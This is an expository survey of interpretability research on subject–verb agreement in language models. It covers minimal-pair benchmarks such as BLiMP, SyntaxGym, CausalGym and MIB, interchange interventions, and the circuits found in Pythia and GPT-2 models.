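Replacing a masculine subject's $u$ with a feminine one's makes the verb plural, as if the model followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. But the model has one direction that distinguishes gender and another that controls the verb, and only the alignment connects them.

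Sutter and colleagues found such an alignment in Pythia-1B, with maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations of distributed alignment search. They proved that rotations can have the same problem, although rotations had a weaker effect in this experiment. Nobody would believe the rule about women, but a plausible algorithm can pass the test in the same way. One example is an addition algorithm tested on Llama-3.1-8B. It has a variable for carrying the one, so moving the value "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the alignment that Sutter and colleagues found, this worked well. But when they deleted the two dimensions the alignment used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. The model seems not to need those dimensions, though it may have compensated for the loss.

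Matching an algorithm under intervention is thus necessary for implementing it but not sufficient. Sutter and colleagues suggest also checking where the model's ordinary states lie before any swap. In their test of actual number agreement between subjects and verbs, states after singular subjects already lay in the region that leads to singular verbs, and states after plural subjects lay in the region that leads to plural verbs. In the gender and carrying examples, the states differed along one direction, but the output depended on another.

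## How grammar tests became test data for circuit analysis

An interchange intervention needs two inputs that differ in one known respect and call for different outputs. For grammar, circuit researchers could adapt sentence pairs that linguists and computer scientists had been writing since 2016 to test how much grammar neural networks have learned. The pairs needed one change before they could be used in interventions, and that change affects how to interpret the results.

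### Tests of what a model knows

Linzen and colleagues could collect over a million agreement problems from Wikipedia because their program only had to find present-tense verbs and record whether each was singular or plural, without identifying the subject. They reserved 90% of the sentences for testing so that rare constructions, such as relative clauses, would appear often enough to study. With a single attractor before the verb, the network's error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word such as "that", and 25% with one that omitted this word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

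Sentences found in a corpus differ in many ways at once, so Linzen and colleagues also wrote their own sentence beginnings to examine the network's activations. Each followed the pattern of "The toys of the boy" or "The toys that the boy". Changing "of" to "that" changes the noun the next verb agrees with from "toys" to "boy". They used ten sets of words and varied whether each noun was singular or plural, which gave 80 beginnings. The network chose the right verb number for all 40 with "of", but made some errors on the 40 with "that".

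An earlier network had been trained to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Gulordava and colleagues instead tested recurrent networks trained only to predict the next word. They gave a network the start of a Wikipedia sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Accuracy was high in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The method needs no classifier or extra training, so it works on any model that predicts the next word.

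Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), which gave the approach its name, replaced sentences found in existing text with sentences written for the test. It covered subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a negative context (*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, 2022). A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. Writing the sentences made it possible to test constructions that are rare in ordinary text, and recurrent networks did badly on some of these, such as the one in "The farmer that the parents love swims".

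By 2019 there were many such studies, each covering a few phenomena with its own measure. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) was designed to cover English grammar more broadly. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena, although Agarwal and colleagues later counted 13 areas. Most of the phenomena are discussed in syntax textbooks and can be illustrated by two sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item, such as "Carlos said that Lori helped him" and "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's data.

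Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set. The majority picked the intended sentence in 96.4% of cases, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped two further sets because people disagreed with the labels too often. Individual judges were right 88.6% of the time. A large version of GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a simple model that uses only five-word sequences scored 61.2%. Guessing would score 50%.

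Gauthier and colleagues released SyntaxGym in 2020. It is much smaller but more finely structured, with fewer than 50 items in each test suite. Each item appears in several conditions that differ only in the feature under test, and all items in a suite are divided into the same regions, such as subject, preposition and verb. The score compares the model's surprisal (the negative log probability of a word) at a chosen region across conditions.

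*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded that some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that the comparison is still fair because both sentences of a pair are equally implausible. That argument does not address the lack of variety. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) found that tests with only a few hand-picked verbs misjudge how well a model generalizes. On a larger set of verbs, models still struggled with agreement on unlikely verbs, but the verb forms they were likely to produce were mostly correct.

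### Why the pairs suited interventions

If two sentences differ only in "author" and "authors", any difference between the model's internal states on them comes from that word. English grammar determines the right answer. The score comes from the probabilities of two words at one position, so a researcher can change an internal state and express the effect on those probabilities as one number.

The last property does not hold for every grammar test. Warstadt and colleagues score whole sentences, and a model can prefer the correct sentence even when it gives the wrong verb a higher probability. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 and "are" 0.03, but gives "numerous" 0.001 after "is" and 0.01 after "are". The ending "are numerous" then has a probability of 0.0003 and "is numerous" only 0.00004, so the model passes the test although its next word would have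 been "is". Warstadt and colleagues found that scoring whole sentences and scoring the critical word gave similar results on average, but one of their models did much worse on agreement with whole-sentence scoring. Only the score at the verb is useful for tracing how a model picks the verb, and only some of BLiMP's sets allow it.

Researchers also used minimal pairs to study the older question of what a model encodes. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on each layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, to tell BLiMP's grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the average of each sentence's fixed word vectors, which contains no information about word order. This baseline scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, on 26 of the 67 sets. In those sets, the words alone are mostly enough to tell the grammatical and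 ungrammatical sentences apart. A classifier could do this by learning the word that differs within each pair, for example if the ungrammatical sentence always contained "ever". He, Chen and colleagues left these sets out of their further analysis. In the other 41, the classifiers trained on GPT-2 XL's layers improved over roughly the first third of the layers.

### Turning an agreement item into a counterfactual pair

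An interchange intervention needs two beginnings that are both grammatical and lead to different verbs. The pair "The author near the senators is" and "The author near the senators are" doesn't work because the two inputs are identical up to the verb. A next-word model therefore computes identical states up to that point, and copying one of these states from one run to the other changes nothing.

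Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built such pairs from SyntaxGym. An item in its suite for agreement across a prepositional phrase has four conditions:

| Sentence | Grammatical |
|---|---|
| The author near the senators is good | yes |
| The author near the senators are good | no |
| The authors near the senator is good | no |
| The authors near the senator are good | yes |

In SyntaxGym, a model passes the item if it prefers "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one. Arora and colleagues kept only the two grammatical conditions. These still differ in two places, because SyntaxGym always gives the second noun the opposite number from the subject. An intervention that copied a state from one to the other could therefore transfer the number of "senator" along with that of "author". So they held the second noun constant:

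- "The author near the senators" should continue with "is".
- "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are".

The pair now isolates the subject's number. A small drawback is that "senators" is an attractor only in the first input, because it agrees with the subject in the second. The pair can still detect a model that uses the nearest-noun rule, which gives "are" for both inputs, but not one that uses the first-noun rule.

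Fewer than 50 items are too few to train a method and test it on new sentences, so Arora and colleagues treated the regions of each suite as slots and combined the fillers of different items. They manually removed options that gave doubtful English. To generate a pair of sentences, their program picks two different values for the slot that matters, such as a singular and a plural subject, and fills every other slot identically.

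They chose SyntaxGym, although BLiMP has many more examples, because this procedure requires grammatical sentences that differ in one feature. SyntaxGym's conditions and aligned regions supply these with little adaptation. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and many of its sets have no obvious second grammatical sentence that calls for a different next word.

CausalGym drops two of SyntaxGym's 33 suites, both on center embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, because grammatical pairs could not be formed from them. It merges six suites on reflexive pronouns, which had separate versions by gender, into three. That leaves 28 tasks, and CausalGym adds a 29th on the gender of pronouns ("John walked because he", "Jane walked because she"). This task depends on which names are usually men's or women's, so it tests knowledge of names as much as grammar.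 The 29 tasks fall into five groups: four on agreement, seven on reflexives and negative polarity items, six on sentences that at first mislead the reader about their structure, four on whether a sentence has begun with a subordinate clause, and eight on long-distance dependencies.

### Comparing methods on the converted tasks

CausalGym scores methods for finding features, such as the direction that represents the subject's number. Each method proposes one direction $a$, of length 1, in the model's residual stream at some word and layer. The intervention then replaces the part of the base sentence's state that lies along $a$ with the corresponding part of the source sentence's state:

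$$f^*(b, s) = f(b) + \big(f(s) \cdot a - f(b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

If the base state is (−1, 5), the source state is (1, 7) and $a$ is (1, 0), the result is (1, 5). The first number comes from the source and the second comes from the base.

Let $y_b$ be the right word for the base sentence, $y_s$ the right word for the source, $p$ the model's probabilities before the intervention and $p^*$ those after it. The effect is the log odds-ratio

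$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

Suppose that after "The author near the senators" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.2, and that the intervention changes these to 0.1 and 0.5. The odds go from 3 to 1 for "is" to 5 to 1 for "are", a 15-fold change, so the effect is the natural logarithm of 15, about 2.7. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0. Arora and colleagues took the highest score across word positions at each layer and averaged these scores over all layers, because they reasoned that information about the subject must be present somewhere in every layer's residual stream to reach the output.

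They compared seven methods on Pythia models of nine sizes, using 400 training examples and 100 new test examples per task. The two most relevant here are the linear probe and distributed alignment search. In this setting, alignment search learns the single direction along which swapping activations between two sentences most raises the probability of the other sentence's word. It performed best at every model size, as one would expect, since it is the only one of the seven that uses the model's output during training.

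That advantage could also come from its power to push the model toward any word at all. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address this worry for probes, and Arora and colleagues adapted the idea by replacing the right answers with arbitrary words. In the control version, "dog" replaces one verb form as the right answer and "give" replaces the other. Grammar gives the model no reason to connect a singular subject with "dog", so a method that can still produce these answers is steering the output in a way that need not be how the model handles number. Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and called the difference selectivity. The table gives both scores, averaged over all 29 tasks, for five of the nine models.

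| Parameters | Effect, alignment search | Effect, probe | Selectivity, alignment search | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In models with 160 million or more parameters, the probe was more selective than alignment search. In the three largest models, so was the simplest supervised method, which subtracts the average state of one kind of sentence from that of the other. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because for models above 70 million parameters Arora and colleagues trained two probes with different settings and reported the better one. Selectivity is also an imperfect correction. The probe's selectivity is often higher than its raw effect, which can happen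 only if its intervention moved "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction, and that shouldn't count in its favor.

The results for single tasks show more clearly where alignment search gets its extra effect. Arora and colleagues also report the effect of copying the whole state from the source sentence, which transfers everything the model has computed at that word. In the smallest model, on agreement across a prepositional phrase, the effect was 3.28 for the whole state, 3.47 for alignment search and 3.15 for the probe. The three effects are similar, and the model gets 77% of the items right.

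On a task with "ever" and "never", the same model is right only 38% of the time. The probe had an effect of 0.10, the same as copying the whole state, but alignment search reached 5.50. Alignment search swaps along one direction, so an effect 55 times that of copying the whole state cannot come only from transferring information about the source sentence. The swap probably put the state into a combination that ordinary sentences never produce, much like the swaps in *Parasite Features*. After the control, alignment search still scored 1.13 on this task and the probe 0.12, so the control removes only part of the problem. Comparing with the whole state seems to me the more informative check, and it needs no arbitrary words.

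CausalGym covers only English, only features with two values and only methods that pick a single direction. Arora and colleagues hoped it would encourage researchers who study human language processing to look beyond model outputs. They also used it to track how two constructions develop during training.

### Four agreement templates

A second line of work also started from agreement but compared ways of finding whole circuits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted data that Finlayson and colleagues built for a 2021 causal study of agreement. It used four templates and pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

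| Template | Example beginning | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether circuits built from a new unit, the sparse autoencoder feature, are smaller and easier to read than circuits built from neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's state as the sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Agreement was a convenient test because the right answer is known and the behavior is easy to understand. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for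 half.

To build such circuits, researchers must estimate how much each unit matters, and running the model once per unit is too slow. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together from the slope of the score. If $n(x)$ is a unit's value on the original input, $n(x')$ its value on the counterfactual input and $m$ the score, the estimated effect of swapping the unit is

$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

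If a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 on "The teacher" to 2.5 on "The teachers", and the score rises by 0.1 per unit of activation, the neuron's estimated effect on the score is 0.2. This estimate is wrong if the slope changes between the two activations, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the slope at ten points between them.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, reused three of the four templates to test an estimate that needs less computation. Their method replaces the slope with coefficients from an older technique for tracing a network's output back through its layers, and it matched integrated gradients in faithfulness without the ten steps. They say they chose tasks to match the standard benchmarks for circuit analysis, with ready-made pairs and a single next word to score, and that this limited them to moderately complex behaviors.

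Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the four templates a standard benchmark and use them to dispute the result from Marks and colleagues that had made the templates known. Marks and colleagues had treated each number in an MLP layer's output vector as a neuron. The 2026 study instead used the neurons' values before the layer combines them into that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality. With the *RelP* estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and the advantage of learned features disappeared. The two studies used different models, but the reversal seems to depend mainly on what counts as a neuron and how its effect is estimated.

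The datasets are small, however. The 2026 study follows Marks and colleagues in using 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per template, whereas Linzen and colleagues tested on about 1.21 million sentences. The relevant subject is also always in the same place within each template, as the second word in three of them and the fifth in the other. A model that simply matched the verb to the noun at that position would therefore get every example in a template right. The four templates together rule out both the first-noun and the nearest-noun rule, since the first-noun rule fails for verbs inside the relative clause and the nearest-noun rule fails for verbs after it. But the studies comparing methods find a separate circuit for each template and then average the scores, so this contrast does not affect their results.

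In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare methods on twelve tasks, including three versions of agreement, one of them named for BLiMP. They object to sentence pairs because the choice of counterfactual can change which circuit is found for the same task. Their own method ranks components using only paraphrases of each input, without a contrasting sentence. On the BLiMP version, its ten top-ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small mattered more than those of three attribution methods that need pairs. But their measure of how much the heads matter still relies on swapping in states from a contrasting input.

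### A benchmark without a grammar task

Comparisons on one or two tasks can mislead, and by 2025 methods had multiplied. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, proposed a common standard with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the states that hold a given variable. It has four main tasks:

- indirect-object sentences like those about Mary and John;
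- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, with the answer in the text;
- multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, from an existing test called ARC.

The second track adds a fifth dataset, RAVEL, about the country, continent and language of cities. None of the five datasets tests a grammatical phenomenon. The indirect-object task comes closest, since its name refers to a grammatical role, but the circuit that performs it in GPT-2 small relies largely on which name occurs twice.

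Mueller and colleagues say they wanted different types of reasoning, levels of difficulty and answer formats. They included the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not, since repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that succeed only on those tasks. They give no specific reason for leaving out grammar, but they write that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and by that standard the omission is informative. They mention CausalGym, along with the original RAVEL, as a benchmark that allows comparisons in narrower domains. CausalGym's subject matter is narrower, but its 29 tasks cover a greater variety of behavior than four tasks can.

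Their design does improve on CausalGym in one respect. In CausalGym, any swap that changes the model's answer to the other sentence's word counts as a success. Mueller and colleagues specify an algorithm with an intermediate variable and choose inputs for which swapping different variables should produce different answers. Suppose the correct choice in the base question is fourth and labeled D. In the source question, the labels are random letters, and the correct choice is second and labeled Q. If a state holds the answer's position, swapping it should make the model output B, the second label in the base question. If it holds the answer's label, the model should output Q. A direction that only pushes the model toward the source's answer fails the test for position.

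An equivalent test for agreement would need a variable between the subject and the verb, such as the subject's number. One could copy the number from one sentence into another with a different verb, then check that "writes" becomes "write" and not a form of the first sentence's verb. The templates of Marks and colleagues could support this test with few changes.

On this benchmark, alignment search again did best at finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single numbers in the state. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, entries that used non-linear functions to locate variables improved substantially on the baselines. Since it has been proved that an unrestricted alignment can make any algorithm fit, such gains need to be checked on new kinds of input. The benchmark's private test set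 for the indirect-object task is a partial check, because it contains names and objects that are absent from the public data.

### From scoring models to scoring methods

Linzen et al. and Warstadt et al. used test sentences to score language models, and the right answers came from the rules of English. CausalGym and the later benchmarks use the same kind of sentence to score methods for explaining a model. The rules of English don't give the right answers there, because they determine that "are" follows "The keys" but not which attention heads should be in the circuit.

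Mueller and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They trained one small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could count how many of its connections each method found. For ordinary models they measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

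The first score is high if small circuits perform well. The second is near zero if circuits of every size behave like the full model and make the same mistakes. Both scores reward methods that reproduce the model's behavior with few connections, regardless of which connections they choose.

Marvin and Linzen treated a network's failure on "The farmer that the parents love swims" as a result worth reporting. In their track for variables, Mueller and colleagues instead remove every example where the model answers the base or the counterfactual input wrongly, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a skill the model lacks. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it removes the sentences that might show the model using a wrong rule, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun.

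The choice of pair also narrows the question because, as Mueller and colleagues note, the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the contrast in an indirect-object sentence is a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. Likewise, contrasting "author" with "authors" defines a task about number. The subject stays in the same place in both sentences, so the pair can reveal where the model keeps the subject's number but gives no direct evidence of how the model decides which noun is the subject.

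A pair for that second question would keep the nouns and their number the same but change which noun the verb agrees with. Linzen and colleagues had already written suitable sentence openings for their recurrent network in 2016. "The toys of the boy" needs a plural verb and "The toys that the boy" needs a singular one. Both are grammatical, and they differ in only one word. Neither the four templates nor any of CausalGym's agreement tasks contains such a contrast.

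## Subject–verb agreement and filler–gap dependencies under both questions

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) divide subject–verb agreement into three steps. A model must register the subject's number, carry it to the position just before the verb, and raise the probability of the matching verb form. The first step is harder in a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet", because the model must take the number from "keys" and ignore "cabinet". Studies since 2018 have explained in growing detail how models carry the number and choose the verb form, but they have explained much less about how models pick the right noun.

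### From recurrent networks to GPT-2

By 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had shown that a recurrent network both encodes and uses the subject's number. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) report in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that Lakretz and colleagues looked for the individual units responsible in 2019 and found signs of separate mechanisms for short and long distances between subject and verb. This finding also bears on the algorithm, since it concerns which parts of the network handle agreement in which sentences.

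Finlayson and colleagues looked for the same division in transformers, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2. They wrote sentence beginnings in six structures. In two of them the verb follows its subject directly, as in "The athlete". In the others, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause come in between. For each beginning they computed $y$, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They then swapped the subject for its other form and computed the ratio again for the same two verb forms. The total effect is

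$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y} - 1$$

Suppose "confuses" is 20 times as likely as "confuse" after "The athlete", so $y$ is 0.05. Suppose also that "confuse" is 50 times as likely as "confuses" after "The athletes", so $y_{\text{swap}}$ is 50. The total effect is then 999. GPT-2's average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came right after the subject, and larger models did not have larger effects. Adverbs raised the effect, and phrases containing an attractor lowered it.

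These scores measure behavior. To study the model's internal states, the researchers kept the sentence the same, set one neuron to the value it has when the subject is swapped, and computed the same ratio. A neuron here is one of the 768 or more numbers in a layer's state. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect of the most important neurons grew steadily toward the top layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. A second model, Transformer-XL, showed the same two patterns. A third, XLNet, showed only one pattern. Finlayson and colleagues suspect this is because XLNet sees its training sentences in many word orders.

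They describe the two profiles as two mechanisms, but part of the difference may follow from the architecture. If the verb comes right after the subject, the model predicts it from the subject's own position, so grammatical number can stay there and affect the prediction up to the last layer. If a word intervenes, attention has to copy the number forward, and after that the state at the subject can no longer affect the verb. If the researchers changed the neurons at the subject, we would therefore expect the effect to drop to zero. The profiles are good evidence about where number matters, but weak evidence that the model uses a different rule in each case.

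Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons mattered in different structures. In GPT-2 Medium, structures with similar linguistic features, such as distance and the presence of an attractor, generally shared more of their top neurons. They chose the layer where this match was closest, so the result somewhat overstates how well the two agree. They also tried to analyze attention heads but got no consistent results.

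### Circuits of features and neurons

Marks and colleagues came closer to an algorithm because they labeled what the parts of their circuits respond to. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they found two pathways in Pythia-70M. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts the same way but also uses features that detect the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. Over 85% of the features in this circuit also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The circuit overlaps less with those for the two templates in which the verb directly follows its subject, which fits the division that Finlayson and colleagues had seen.

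The relative-clause circuit that the researchers annotated has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. It does give the first hint of how a model might handle structure, since a model that detects where a modifier begins could retain the grammatical number of the noun before it. But in these two templates that noun is always the first noun, so the circuit fits the first-noun rule equally well.

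The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are nearly complete as well as faithful, meaning that ablating them removes almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The result held when they ranked neurons without any counterfactual sentences. It locates the computation and indicates how concentrated it is, but the count leaves out the attention heads, which have to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

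### Agreement during training

Yao and colleagues followed the mechanism through training, using saved copies of Pythia-1B and of ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 attention heads. Their main test uses sentence openings like "The guard near the doctors", in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the right verb form the higher probability after both openings.

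At step 512 of training, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because they all preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models got a median of 96.9% right and Pythia-1B got 99.0%. The final scores were lower, at 91.7% and 94.8%, and Pythia-1B's final errors involved attractors whose number differs from the subject's.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) gives a clearer picture of those first steps. It studies only behavior, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models first preferred the more frequent form of each verb, "is" over "are" but "admire" over "admires". Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose for plural subjects followed by a plural attractor and fell for singular subjects followed by one, as the nearest-noun rule predicts.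 Accuracy improved in all conditions only later. The pair score that Yao and colleagues use would be zero in both early phases, because the two sentences of a pair have the same attractor and a model following either rule gives the same verb for both.

To trace the components behind the behavior, Yao and colleagues defined the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the original sentence's verb form is than the other form. For a set of components $C$, they measured

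$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

Here $G_b$ is the gap on the original sentences and $G_s$ is the gap for the same verb forms on the counterfactual ones. The other two terms are the gaps on the original sentences after setting $C$ to its average activations or to its activations on the counterfactual sentence. At 100% necessity, the model has no preference between the verb forms without $C$. At 100% sufficiency, swapping in $C$'s counterfactual activations changes the model's preference as much as swapping the subject.

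The table covers Pythia-1B at different points in training. The second column shows roughly how many MLP neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both measures. The remaining columns show the lower of the two scores for each of three attention heads, where 13.7 means head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
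| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model kept choosing verbs about equally well while one head replaced another. The neurons changed much less than the heads, since 18 of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were still among the 31 at the end, but they fed a different head. To trace which head a neuron fed, Yao and colleagues intervened on the neuron twice, the second time holding one head at its original value. They counted the part of the effect that disappeared as passing through that head. The shrinkage was mostly over by step 18,000 in this model.

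The smaller models also needed fewer neurons at the end of training than at step 2,000, in one case 6 instead of 462. In two of them the number jumped back up late in training, at the points where their training error spiked. The leading head changed in six of the ten, in no consistent direction. According to Yao and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that Pythia's algorithm for agreement stays the same while the components change. That study worked at the coarser level of whole heads and MLP layers. If the finding is right, the reorganization moves the same procedure to other parts of the network, which is a change at Marr's implementation level.

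### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

For the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit for one route, from the subject through head 13.7 to the verb. They collected 21 candidate neurons, most of them with the *RelP* estimate and a few by hand, and removed the three that mattered least. What remains divides into the steps they began with:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, detect plural nouns. One in layer 9 has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that are not nouns. For these neurons a singular noun is simply the absence of a plural one.
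- Head 13.7 carries the number from the subject to the last word before the verb.
- Eight neurons at that last word, in layers 14 and 15, act on the verb. Three promote the right form. Five work against it, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, and ablating all five widens the agreement gap by 24.7%.

On new sentences of the same type, the agreement gap is 3.48, so the right form is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the circuit reduces the gap to 0.76, and swapping in its counterfactual activations reverses it to −2.29:

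$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%$$

The head together with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many as in the circuit, scores 83% and 88%. Replacing the activations of the neurons outside the circuit with activations from a sentence of the opposite number left the gap at 3.54, so little else within the route they chose carries information about grammatical number.

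Distributed alignment search narrowed the head's contribution to a single direction in its 256-dimensional output before the final projection. This direction scores 71% on both measures, against 67% and 68% for the whole head, and the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. There is little sign that the search exaggerated the direction's effect, as it did with "ever" and "never" in CausalGym, because swapping the whole head has nearly as large an effect.

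The circuit also works on sentences that played no part in building it.

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original type) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
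| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% when the researchers added adjectives, began sentences with a phrase such as "At the office", or used subjects and verbs from outside the original vocabulary. It dropped to 42% when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model still handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so other components must account for its performance. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons that act on the verb may be specific to the position after a noun phrase.

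The other failure involved sentences in which the verb directly follows the subject. Copying the circuit's activations from these sentences into the other types gave sufficiencies of 53% to 59%, while copying in the opposite direction gave 85% to 93%. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word, so the model doesn't have to move the subject's number to a later word. This fits the GPT-2 profiles, which also differed when subject and verb were adjacent.

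### How the model finds the subject

Yao and colleagues describe in detail how grammatical number reaches the verb. Several features of their study limit what we can learn from it about why the number of "guard" reaches the verb and that of "doctors" doesn't.

The researchers tested the ten neurons at the subject on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, each placed after "The" with no sentence around it. A neuron that responds to any plural noun should also respond to a plural attractor. Its activation doesn't mark a noun as the subject, so the model must select the subject somewhere else. The circuit also omits the first MLP layer. Replacing that layer's output at the subject with its average badly damages predictions, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the layer constructs the number feature.

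The selection would most naturally happen in the attention weights, but the method that ranked the neurons treats those weights as fixed. It can therefore score a neuron for contributing to the information that head 13.7 moves, but not for steering the head's attention toward the subject.

The researchers repeated the swap for one source word at a time, changing only what head 13.7 reads from that word. Swapping what it reads from the subject scored 0.38, from the preposition 0.18, and from the attractor 0.016. The low score for the attractor does not show that the head ignores it, because the two sentences of a pair have the same attractor. The swap there exchanges nearly identical information and would score close to zero even if the head attended to the attractor heavily.

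The behavioral evidence is better. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the subject is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb, yet Pythia-1B prefers the right verb by a wide margin, so neither simple rule fully explains this model's behavior. But every noun in these opening phrases is singular, and the plural detectors hardly respond to singular nouns. "At the offices, the guard near the doctor" would be a harder test, because both a first-noun signal and a plural signal from the wrong word would favor "are".

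The preposition is the most promising lead. At step 2,000, almost none of head 13.7's contribution came from there, but by the end of training a good part of it did. Some earlier component must have copied the subject's number to the preposition, and Marks and colleagues found features at the same position in Pythia-70M that detect the start of a modifier. Yao and colleagues acknowledge leaving the neurons at the preposition out of their final circuit, which they call a sparse picture of one route. To study selection directly, they could copy states between the openings that Linzen and colleagues wrote in 2016, such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", and look for components that change the verb.

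### Other kinds of agreement and other languages

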